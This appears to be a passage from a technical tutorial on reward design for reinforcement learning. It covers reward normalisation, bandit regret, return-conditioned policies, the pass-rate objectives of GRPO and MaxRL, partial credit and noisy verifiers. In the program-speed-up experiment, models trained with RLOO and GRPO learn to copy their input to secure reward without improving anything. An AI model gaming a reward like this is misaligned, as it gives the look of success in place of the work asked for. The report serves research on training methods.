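Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how much the typical gradient size varied across 57 Atari games. Without reward clipping, it varied by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could have suited every game. The variation fell to almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, it chased ghosts, which the clipped agent had no reason to do. In Time Pilot, however, it targeted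 the valuable mothership and scored less than the clipped agent, which shot at any enemy. Both agents considered rewards only about a dozen seconds ahead, so the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the true rewards, pursued a large reward that led to a lower score in the long run.

Normalisation also works poorly when the scale changes within a task. Dann and Thangarajah built a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong and switches to the game Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress past the Pong phase. The first large rewards probably raised σ so much that the errors from Pong became negligible, although the agent had to play Pong well to reach Atlantis. An agent that compressed its targets with a function close to a square root got somewhat further.

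Their own solution splits each reward into parts, each between −1 and 1. The first part covers the first point of reward, the second covers the next 2 points, the third the next 4, and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, since 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. The engineer still has to choose a maximum reward, because the number of parts sets it. But each part covers twice as much as the one before, so 21 parts are enough for rewards up to about two million, and a generous guess adds only a few parts.

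It is hard to predict whether normalisation will help. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to control simulated robots. Normalising the targets of the value network was crucial on two of the five tasks, helped slightly on two others and clearly hurt performance on the fifth. Normalising the advantages within each batch made little difference.

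GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which normalises each question separately and so removes more information than a single scale for all questions would. A group with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages, −1 and +1, as a group with scores of 0 and 1. If there is also a KL penalty, the division changes the penalty's weight relative to the original rewards. Dividing rewards by 0.1 has the same effect on this balance as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by ten, so the penalty is weakest on the questions where the answers hardly differ in quality.

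### Methods that need a ceiling

Some methods need the engineer to supply the highest possible reward, because they have to decide whether an action they have barely tried could still be the best. R-max, a classic exploration algorithm, treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as though it earned the maximum reward forever. The agent then either finds that the action is as good as assumed or gathers the data that corrects the assumption.

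Setting the initial estimates high is a simpler way to do the same thing. Suppose a learner always picks the action with the highest estimated value, and A and B again earn 3 and 7. If both estimates start at 0 and the learner tries A first, A's estimate rises above 0 and the learner never tries B. If both start at 10, A's estimate falls below B's, so the learner tries B and eventually settles on it. But starting too high wastes time. If each try moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received, the learner tries A 6 times when the estimates start at 10 and 53 times when they start at 1,000.

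Sun and colleagues showed that shifting the rewards has the same effect. Networks usually start with value estimates near zero. If the engineer subtracts 0.1 from every reward and γ is 0.99, all the true values fall by 10, so the initial estimates are too high. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, such a shift made learning much faster and beat a standard method that adds a bonus for reaching rarely visited places. Adding a constant instead makes untried actions look bad, which is useful when the agent must learn from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't test its guesses. A shift can therefore determine whether the learner finds the best policy, even though it doesn't change which policy is best.

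Other methods predict a probability distribution over returns, where a return is the total reward from a point onwards. These methods need the range of possible returns in advance. One of them, C51, spreads the probability over 51 evenly spaced values from −10 to 10. It records any larger return as 10, so it can't distinguish an action that returns 15 from one that returns 40. Widening the range to ±1,000 would fix that, but the values would then be 40 apart instead of 0.4, which is too coarse for a game where most returns are small.

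### The price of an unknown range

Bandit problems show most precisely how much it helps to know the range of the rewards. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The regret after T rounds is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm, minus the expected total reward from the method actually used.

The standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm picks the arm with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus for an arm chosen n times by round t is the width of the reward range times √(2 ln t / n). For rewards between 0 and 1, an arm tried 100 times by round 10,000 has a bonus of 0.43. If the rewards actually run from 0 to 100, the bonus should be 43, and with 0.43 the player may abandon the best arm after a few unlucky results. If the assumed range is ten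 times too wide, the player is safe from this mistake but needs about a hundred times as many tries to rule out a bad arm, because the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

A player who knows the range can guarantee both that the regret on any particular problem eventually grows only as fast as ln T and that the regret on the worst possible problem grows no faster than about √T. *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji and Stoltz, 2020) proves that a player who doesn't know the range can't guarantee both. If the worst-case guarantee grows like Φ(T), the regret on every problem with at least one inferior arm must grow at least as fast as T/Φ(T).

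For a million rounds, ln T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. Leaving out constants, a player who doesn't know the range and wants the √T worst-case guarantee must accept regret of order 1,000 on ordinary problems too, instead of 14. Weakening the worst-case guarantee to T^0.75, about 32,000, lowers regret on ordinary problems to T^0.25, about 32. Hadiji and Stoltz also constructed an algorithm that achieves any such compromise, so their limit is essentially tight.

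The proof relies on rare, very large rewards. Suppose arm A gives an average reward of 0.5 and arm B gives 0.6. Now change A so that once in 10,000 tries it gives a reward of 2,000.5, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average rises to 0.7, above B's. A player who has tried A 100 times has only a 1% chance of having seen the large reward, and so can't tell the two versions of A apart. A player who knows that no reward exceeds 1 can rule out the second version, but one who doesn't know the maximum has to keep trying A. Only an unknown maximum causes this difficulty. Hadiji and Stoltz cite earlier work that achieved the ln T rate when the maximum was known but the minimum was not.

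### Asking for a particular return

In most reinforcement learning, the program searches for the highest return itself, but a return-conditioned policy requires the user to specify the desired return. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained such a policy on recorded episodes. For each step, they computed the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, and trained the model to predict the recorded action from this sum and the recent history. This is supervised learning with known targets, since the record shows which action the agent took. To use the model, one enters a desired return and, after each action, subtracts the reward received from it before the model acts again.

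Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training approximates, as *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s).

Here P(a | s) is how often the recorded agent took action a in situation s, and the fraction raises the probability of actions that were more likely than average to lead to the return R. If no recorded episode came near R, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the formula is undefined. The trained network still outputs an action, but the data don't determine which one.

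Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tried. In the Atari game Seaquest, requesting a score above the best recorded one produced scores above that record. But *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) shows that the effect of such requests depends on the network. The paper compares Decision Transformer with the simpler network from *RvS* on a simulated two-legged walker. When most of the recorded episodes were poor, the simpler network's performance collapsed for requests beyond the best recorded return, while Decision Transformer's stayed steady.

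Decision Transformer's performance held steady, apparently because the model disregarded the requested return. It receives the return and the situation as separate tokens, so it can disregard a return unlike any it has seen. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the two into one token, performance fell as sharply as the simpler network's. To remedy this, they trained more on the best episodes and trained the simpler network to choose the same actions as in those episodes when the requested return exceeded the recorded maximum.

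A policy that ignores the requested return can also fail. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) tested the *RvS* network on a maze in which no recorded episode went all the way from the start to the goal. When asked for a return that no episode had achieved from the start, the policy did what the recorded agent usually did there. In one dataset, this led to places from which the records showed the way to the goal, and the policy nearly matched stronger methods. In another, the usual first move led away from the goal, and the policy failed.

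Even requests within the recorded range may have little effect. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved scores matched almost perfectly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, found that models of this kind hardly responded to the request on that task. Over nine datasets of simulated movement, Decision Transformer's typical gap between requested and achieved scores was 21 points, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Yang and Zhang reduced the gap to 9 by also training a value network and penalising the policy whenever a higher request led to an action with a lower estimated value. In theory, a very high request then selects the action with the highest estimated value, so the user needn't know the maximum. The proof assumes that the recorded data cover every possible action, and the result can be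 no better than the value estimates.

### High requests select for luck

In a random environment, a high return may come from good decisions or good luck, and Bayes' rule doesn't separate the two. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions that the recorded agent chose equally often. One always returns 1. Another is a gamble that returns 1 half of the time but −2.5 on average. The third is another gamble, which never returns exactly 1.

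Two thirds of the episodes that paid 1 came from the safe action and one third from the first gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 on average, even though the safe action guarantees 1. More data would only make it copy the proportions more exactly. Conditioning on a return above 1 would be even worse, because only a gamble can pay that much.

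Paster and colleagues' solution groups episodes by the agent's actions, ignoring chance events, and labels each episode with its group's average return. The requested return is then an expected return. With the best request for each method, their policy scored 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the best possible average. The ordinary version scored 0.80 and 0.57.

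Selecting the best episodes and imitating them carries the same risk. Russo analysed a problem with 100 arms whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One arm averages 0.9 and nearly always gives a reward close to that, while the other 99 average 0.5 and mostly give rewards that are either very low or nearly 1. A policy that imitates only results above 0.8 favours the good arm, which exceeds that threshold 92% of the time, compared with 30% for a typical volatile arm. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm exceeds it 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm 6.4%, so the policy shifts towards the worse arms.

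Russo also describes a way to turn returns into successes and failures so that imitating the successes never lowers the expected return. The method scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and counts each episode as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. This requires knowing both ends of the range, but errors at the two ends have different effects. Suppose a policy picks A and B equally often, with returns of 3 and 7. On a range from 0 to 10, they succeed with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the new policy picks B 70% of the time. If the assumed maximum is 100, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.07. The new policy still picks B 70% of the time, but only 5% of episodes are successes, so the learner has a tenth as many examples to imitate. If the assumed range is −100 to 100, the probabilities are 0.515 and 0.535, and the new policy picks B only 51% of the time. The new policy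 therefore depends on the assumed minimum but not on the scale, the reverse of what happens with a KL penalty.

### Estimating the maximum

Sometimes the definition of the reward sets its maximum. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can't exceed 1, a negative Brier score can't exceed 0, and nobody can win a game of Pong by more than 21 points. These bounds are certain, but they may not be achievable. For example, if a test's answer key has errors, a solver that answers every question correctly will score below 100%.

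In other cases one can prove a bound. If no step earns more than 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Proofs can also use the structure of a problem. For example, the reward for a delivery route that visits every stop and returns to its start might be minus the route's length. Removing one leg leaves a network that still connects all the stops, so the route can't be shorter than the shortest such network. A program can compute that shortest network quickly, even when finding the best route would take far too long.

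When neither kind of bound is available, people use the best result so far. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' method for favouring good episodes calls for the highest return an expert could get, but they used the highest return in the dataset instead. This lower bound on the maximum suits a return-conditioned policy, which needs a requested return that someone has achieved, but it doesn't suit optimistic exploration. If the best reward so far is 7 and the learner uses 7 as the maximum, optimism won't lead it to look for an untried action that earns 9.

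More data makes a new record less likely but doesn't limit its size. After n independent results from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the next one beats them all is 1/(n + 1). This guarantee is weaker during training, because the policy that produces the results keeps changing. A proved bound and the current record together limit how much further improvement is possible. If the connecting network in the delivery example is 80 kilometres long and the best route found so far is 100, the best possible route is between 80 and 100 kilometres long, so further search can save at most 20 kilometres.

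## What can be learned from yes-or-no feedback alone?

If rewards can only be 1 for yes and 0 for no, the engineer knows their scale and maximum, but each answer gives the learner at most one bit of information. That can be enough to learn a quantile of an unknown quantity, the class of a picture or a way of solving mathematics problems, though this often takes many more examples. We assume for now that every answer is correct.

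### Was the outcome above the guess?

Suppose a seller names a price ŷ for a house and finds out only whether the best offer, y, is above it. The seller can't compute the error ŷ − y but does know its sign, which is enough to compute the gradient of the pinball loss. For a chosen level τ between 0 and 1, this loss is τ(y − ŷ) if y is above ŷ and (1 − τ)(ŷ − y) if y is below. Its derivative with respect to ŷ is −τ in the first case and 1 − τ in the second, however far y is from ŷ.

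With w = 1, b = 0.5 and an area of 2, the earlier model guesses 2.5. If the learning rate is 0.1 and τ = 0.9, a best offer above 2.5 raises w by 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.18 and b by 0.09, so the guess becomes 2.95. A best offer below 2.5 lowers w by 0.02 and b by 0.01, so the guess becomes 2.45. The upward move is nine times as large as the downward one, so the two balance when offers fall below the guess nine times as often as above it. The guess therefore settles at the 90th percentile of the best offers. With τ = 0.5, it would settle at the median.

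A model can also learn the mean offer from this kind of feedback if the seller picks the comparison price at random. Suppose the offer y lies between 0 and M, and the seller draws a price t uniformly from that range. The offer exceeds t with probability y/M, so a target of M for "yes" and 0 for "no" averages to y. By the conditional-mean argument, a model trained on these targets with squared error learns the mean offer. But the seller must know an upper limit M, and the targets are very noisy. With M = 10, an offer of 3.5 produces a target of either 0 or 10.

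### Learning from "it is not this class"

A complementary label names a class that an example does not belong to. If labellers choose at random which wrong class to exclude, a simple target equals the true one on average. With K classes, this target is 2 − K for the excluded class and 1 for every other class. In the earlier example, the picture shows a cat and the classes are cat, chicken and dog. If the labeller reports only that it is not a dog, the target is 1 for cat, 1 for chicken and −1 for dog.

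The derivatives are still the prediction minus the target, which gives −0.8, −0.7 and 1.5. The step raises the scores for cat and chicken and lowers the score for dog. If the label had been "not a chicken", the derivatives would have been −0.8, 1.3 and −0.5. The two sets average to −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, the same as with the full label "cat".

With 1,000 classes, the target for the excluded class would be −998, and the training steps would be extremely noisy. The loss −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the excluded class, gives smaller steps. Its derivatives in the example are −0.2, −0.3 and 0.5, and with enough data it leads to the same probabilities. Both methods depend on how labellers choose the class to exclude. If they exclude "chicken" for every cat and every dog because that is the easiest choice, no number of labels will teach the model to tell cats from dogs.

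### Three functions of the pass rate

A language model has far too many possible answers to be corrected one class at a time. Instead, it samples an answer to a question, and a verifier marks the answer right or wrong. The pass rate p is the probability that one sampled answer is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so maximising expected reward means maximising the average pass rate over the training questions.

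Davis and Recht show that common algorithms maximise different increasing functions of a question's pass rate, p. By the chain rule, the gradient of such a function h(p) is h′(p)∇p. These algorithms therefore all push pass rates up, but differ in the weight h′(p) they give each question.

REINFORCE uses p itself, so every question has a weight of 1. Another common method samples several answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. A right answer a appears among the kept ones with probability π(a)/p, so the average gradient is

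Σ (π(a)/p) ∇log π(a) = ∇p/p = ∇log p,

where the sum runs over the right answers. Training on correct answers alone thus maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. With a fixed number of samples this is only approximate, because the program has to skip the question when no sample is right.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no reward. In large groups, the weight is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

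| Method | Function of p | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answers only | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

Suppose an update could raise either one question's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 or another's from 0.50 to 0.51. REINFORCE gives the two gains equal weight. GRPO gives the first about 4 times as much weight as the second, and training on correct answers gives it about 35 times as much.

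The weights multiply ∇p, which is small when right answers are rare. In the earlier example with two actions and p = 0.01, REINFORCE's average gradient was a hundredth of the supervised one. GRPO's is about a tenth. Training on correct answers gives the full supervised gradient, but only when the model produces a correct answer, whereas supervised learning gives it at every step.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of function matters much in principle. For a single question, all three functions have the same maximum. For many questions, a sufficiently flexible model maximizes any of the three by reaching a pass rate of 1 on every question. They see no reason to prefer another function to p itself, and compare the debate to the one over the best loss for classification. Their argument covers only where training would end up. The weights can still matter if training stops earlier, or if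 improving on one question makes the model worse at another.

Even a weight of 1/p doesn't guarantee fast progress. Russo shows that the gain from a full round of imitating successes depends on how much the actions' chances of success differ. When the model makes only one choice, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. If a policy chooses with equal probability between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Always choosing the better action would give 50.5%.

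### Maximum likelihood from sampled answers

In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) argue that the logarithm of the pass rate, log p, is the natural quantity to maximise. If a model classifies pictures by sampling a label, p is the probability it gives to the right label, and −log p is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On this view, people use expected reward for harder tasks only because they can't compute log p for those tasks. Davis and Recht are more cautious, because a question with many correct answers has no single label whose likelihood could be maximised.

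The two objectives are related through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is right. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The standard series for the logarithm is

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and taking gradients term by term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

REINFORCE keeps only the first term. The k-th term equals (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p, so the first term is half of the total at p = 0.5 but a hundredth of it at p = 0.01.

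The method, MaxRL, is a small change to REINFORCE. Both sum the log-probability gradients of the right answers, but REINFORCE divides the sum by the number of samples N, while MaxRL divides it by the number of successes and makes no update if there are none. At least one success occurs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the average gradient in that case is ∇p/p, so the overall weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)/p. This is the sum of the first N terms of the series. At p = 0.01, the weight is 1 for one sample, 14.9 for 16 samples and 72 for 128. Extra samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only make the gradient less noisy.

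In practice all three methods also subtract the group's mean reward. (For MaxRL this removes the last of the N terms.) The advantages for groups of eight answers are then:

| Method | 2 right: each right answer | 2 right: each wrong answer | 6 right: each right answer | 6 right: each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
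| MaxRL | 3 | −1 | 0.33 | −1 |

Within a group, the three methods' advantages differ only by a constant factor, which acts like a change in learning rate. The methods differ in how much weight they give each question relative to the others. The advantages of the right answers add up to 1.5 in both groups under REINFORCE and to 3.5 in both under GRPO. Under MaxRL, they add up to 6 for the harder question and 2 for the easier one.

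### What the logarithm gains in practice

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where they could also compute the cross-entropy loss exactly. An untrained network guesses the right class about once in 1,000 tries. REINFORCE made no real progress from that starting point. GRPO learned, but less well than MaxRL, which came close to ordinary supervised training when it had 1,024 or more samples per picture. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which REINFORCE also stalled and GRPO fell short of supervised training. Starting from an untrained network is an extreme case, however, and Tajwar and colleagues note that REINFORCE produces usable gradients on a pretrained model.

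In the next experiment, a small network learned to navigate a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze beat RLOO with 128. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the mean reward of the other attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a model with 360 million parameters trained on the same questions for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes, while MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and kept improving.

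The largest experiment used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics questions. On four benchmarks, the MaxRL models were at least as accurate as the GRPO models when giving a single answer. MaxRL also raised pass@k above both the original model and the GRPO model in 7 of 8 comparisons, whereas GRPO often lowered pass@k at large k. To reach the same pass@k, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models. Needing fewer samples helps only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, can pick out the right answer among them.

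To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, count the correct ones, and compute the share of all possible sets of k answers from those n that contain at least one correct answer. With 8 answers, 2 of them correct, 55 of the 70 possible sets of four contain a correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 0.79.

Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, trained a model to write formally verified programs and found no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. These were early runs, not a controlled comparison, but they fit Davis and Recht's view that the best function depends on the task.

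### Groups without a gradient

When all the answers in a group get the same mark, all three methods, including GRPO, give no gradient. For G answers and a pass rate of p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, that is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 17% at p = 0.2 and 92% at p = 0.01. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore reserves full-strength GRPO updates for questions with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that several measures of the learning signal, including the expected number of right–wrong answer pairs, are highest at p = 0.5.

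The average pass rate can hide how common it is for all the sampled answers to a question to get the same mark. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 0.325 for a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. If every question had that rate, two sampled answers would get the same mark 56% of the time. The actual figure was 90%, because in their samples the model never solved 57.5% of the questions and always solved 22.5%.

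With groups of four answers, 69% of the groups that Nie and colleagues logged in one training run had no gradient. After 200 steps of a GRPO variant, accuracy had risen only from 25.5% to 28.4%. With groups of eight, accuracy reached 81.7%. They also tried a fixed advantage of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, regardless of the group's other scores. This gave an accuracy of 73.8% with groups of four and 85.8% with groups of eight.

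When every answer in a group is wrong, the fixed rule lowers the probability of those answers, which raises the total probability of all others. Nie and colleagues prove that this increases the chance of success on average. But the update doesn't indicate which of the other answers is right. If the right answer is very rare, it gains very little probability, and most of the increase goes to other wrong answers. Consistent with this, the fixed rule raised pass@1 by 11.9 points but pass@100 by only 2.2, so training mostly increased the frequency of correct answers that the model could already produce. Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL worked better when they skipped all-wrong groups than when they lowered the probability of those answers.

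### Answers the model never samples

If a model's pass rate on a question is 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 sampled answers contains a right one 0.16% of the time. If the pass rate is zero, no amount of sampling will produce a right answer. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's performance and the share of questions on which all its answers were wrong. This doesn't prove that such questions hinder training, since a weaker model would fail more questions anyway.

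A model can learn to solve problems it never solved before by practising on related ones. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MaxRL to train a model with 124 million parameters on puzzles about which person lives on which floor. Before reinforcement learning, one version of the model solved 0.03% of its attempts at puzzles of the sizes it would practise on, and none of 65,536 attempts at larger puzzles with 12 people. After training, it solved 16.9% of attempts at the practised sizes and 5.6% at the 12-person puzzles, though it had never trained on puzzles that large. Training took 12,000 updates with 512 answers each, or about 6 million answers.

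### More samples and easier problems

The most direct remedy is to sample more answers. At a pass rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one right answer is 8% with 8 samples, 47% with 64 and 99% with 512. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method called DAPO that detects groups with identical marks and samples again. If it drew fresh groups of eight for the same question, it would need about 100 answers, on average, to get a group with both right and wrong answers. Moving on to other questions takes less computation, but the model doesn't learn to answer the hard one.

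Engineers can also make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) supplies the first part of a reference solution and lets the model write the rest. Supplying more of the solution usually makes the model succeed more often, so a program can adjust the length until some attempts succeed and others fail. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a small model help from a stronger one on questions the small model fails more than half of the time. The help goes into the prompt, and the small model never trains on the stronger model's answers. Both methods need more than yes-or-no feedback, since someone or something must already be able to solve at least part of the problem.

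Yang's model wrote its own practice problems instead. It earned a reward for proposing a problem that exactly one of its several attempts solved, and a problem was kept for later use only if a program checker had accepted at least one solution. Direct training had failed at first because the original model produced verified programs only 0.4% of the time. Yang raised this to 26.6% by repeatedly training the model on its own accepted outputs. Practising on the test problems, with the checker's verdicts but no solutions, then raised the success rate on them to 81.5%. These figures come from single runs of one model with 3 billion parameters. The trained model solved 36.2% and 17.2% of the problems in two other programming sets.

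### Partial credit

Partial credit replaces the yes or no with a score, so some failures count as better than others. For code, an obvious score is the fraction of tests a program passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found no lasting benefit from using this score. With the RLOO training algorithm, models rewarded by the fraction of tests passed solved 40.8% of problems with one answer, compared with 41.0% for models rewarded only when every test passed. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may use an approach that can never pass the tenth.

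Partial credit can also make performance worse. Yang tried giving points for features such as complete code blocks and the required parts of a specification, and final performance repeatedly dropped. When every program in a group fails, these points still rank some programs above others, so the update favours features that may have nothing to do with correctness. Yang therefore used these features only to decide which outputs were eligible, and used the checker to set the reward.

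Better results are possible when the score measures something the designer really wants. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) turns a score between 0 and 1 into many yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold the score might exceed. Its method, TailRL, takes the logarithm of the probability of exceeding each threshold and maximises the average over all thresholds. With a yes-or-no reward, TailRL is the same as MaxRL.

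For each threshold, TailRL divides the credit equally among the answers that exceed it. Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Three answers share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3 = 0.067. Only the best answer exceeds the thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, so it gets another 0.6, for a total of 0.667. It counts ten times as much as each answer that scored 0.2, compared with four times under REINFORCE.

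Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested this on mazes in which a path earned partial credit for ending near the goal and full credit only for being as short as possible. They started from models that found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time. TailRL learned even from the weakest of these, but RLOO and GRPO, given the same partial credit, did not do so reliably. The differences were small when the starting model was better.

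They also trained a model to speed up programs. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speed-up, so a copy of the original earned 1. An incorrect program earned 0. At the start, 74.4% of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with RLOO and GRPO soon learned to copy their input, so more than 98% of their programs were correct but none were faster. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs, but its average speed-up during training reached 2.92, counting each incorrect program as zero.

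## What happens when the yes or no is sometimes wrong?

A model can learn from a verifier that makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random and the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Random mistakes mainly weaken the training signal. Mistakes that depend on some feature of the answer are more dangerous, because the model may learn to produce that feature instead of right answers. Both kinds occur even when the verifier has a reference answer or tests to check against.

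### How random errors shrink the signal

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false negative, in which a checker rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3.

Write ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer, and ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a given right one. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. If r is the true reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, both cases fit one formula:

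expected observed reward = ρ⁺ + J·r, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

J is Youden's index, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose answers are random.

Suppose ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.3, so J = 0.6. Right answers get an average reward of 0.7, and wrong answers get 0.1. The 0.1 that both receive acts like a baseline and doesn't change the average REINFORCE gradient. The difference between right and wrong answers is 0.6, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier, so the average gradient is 0.6 times as large.

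GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, and the errors change that too. If the true pass rate is p, the verifier accepts a share q = ρ⁺ + Jp of the answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups, the errors multiply GRPO's gradient by J√(p(1 − p))/√(q(1 − q)). The table gives this factor for three verifiers, all with J = 0.6.

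| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

On hard questions, false positives do far more damage than false negatives. If a model gives 1,000 answers to a question with a pass rate of 0.01, the verifier in the first row accepts 7 of the 10 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 7 of the 106 rewarded answers are right. A verifier with false negatives but no false positives would miss some right answers, but it would never reward a wrong one.

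### Learning, drift and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where GRPO ends up if such errors continue throughout training. In the simplest version of their analysis, a policy gives either a right answer, with probability p, or a wrong one. As in the earlier example with actions A and B, a single parameter sets p. The average update to that parameter is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers, which is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A small change in the parameter changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The pass rate therefore moves at a speed proportional to

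(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the pass rate rises or falls. If J is above zero, the pass rate rises towards 1. If J is zero, it only drifts randomly because of sampling. If J is below zero, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training drives the pass rate towards 0. Rad and colleagues summarise the case where J is positive as "rate, not fate": noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, although the table above implies a larger delay on very hard questions.

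They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
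|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the formula. At a pass rate of 0.13, J/σ is more than twice as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. Above a pass rate of 0.5, J/σ is larger with only false positives, so a verifier that never rejects a right answer would be better late in training. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening model may have written answers too long for the token limit, which automatically scored zero and added false negatives.

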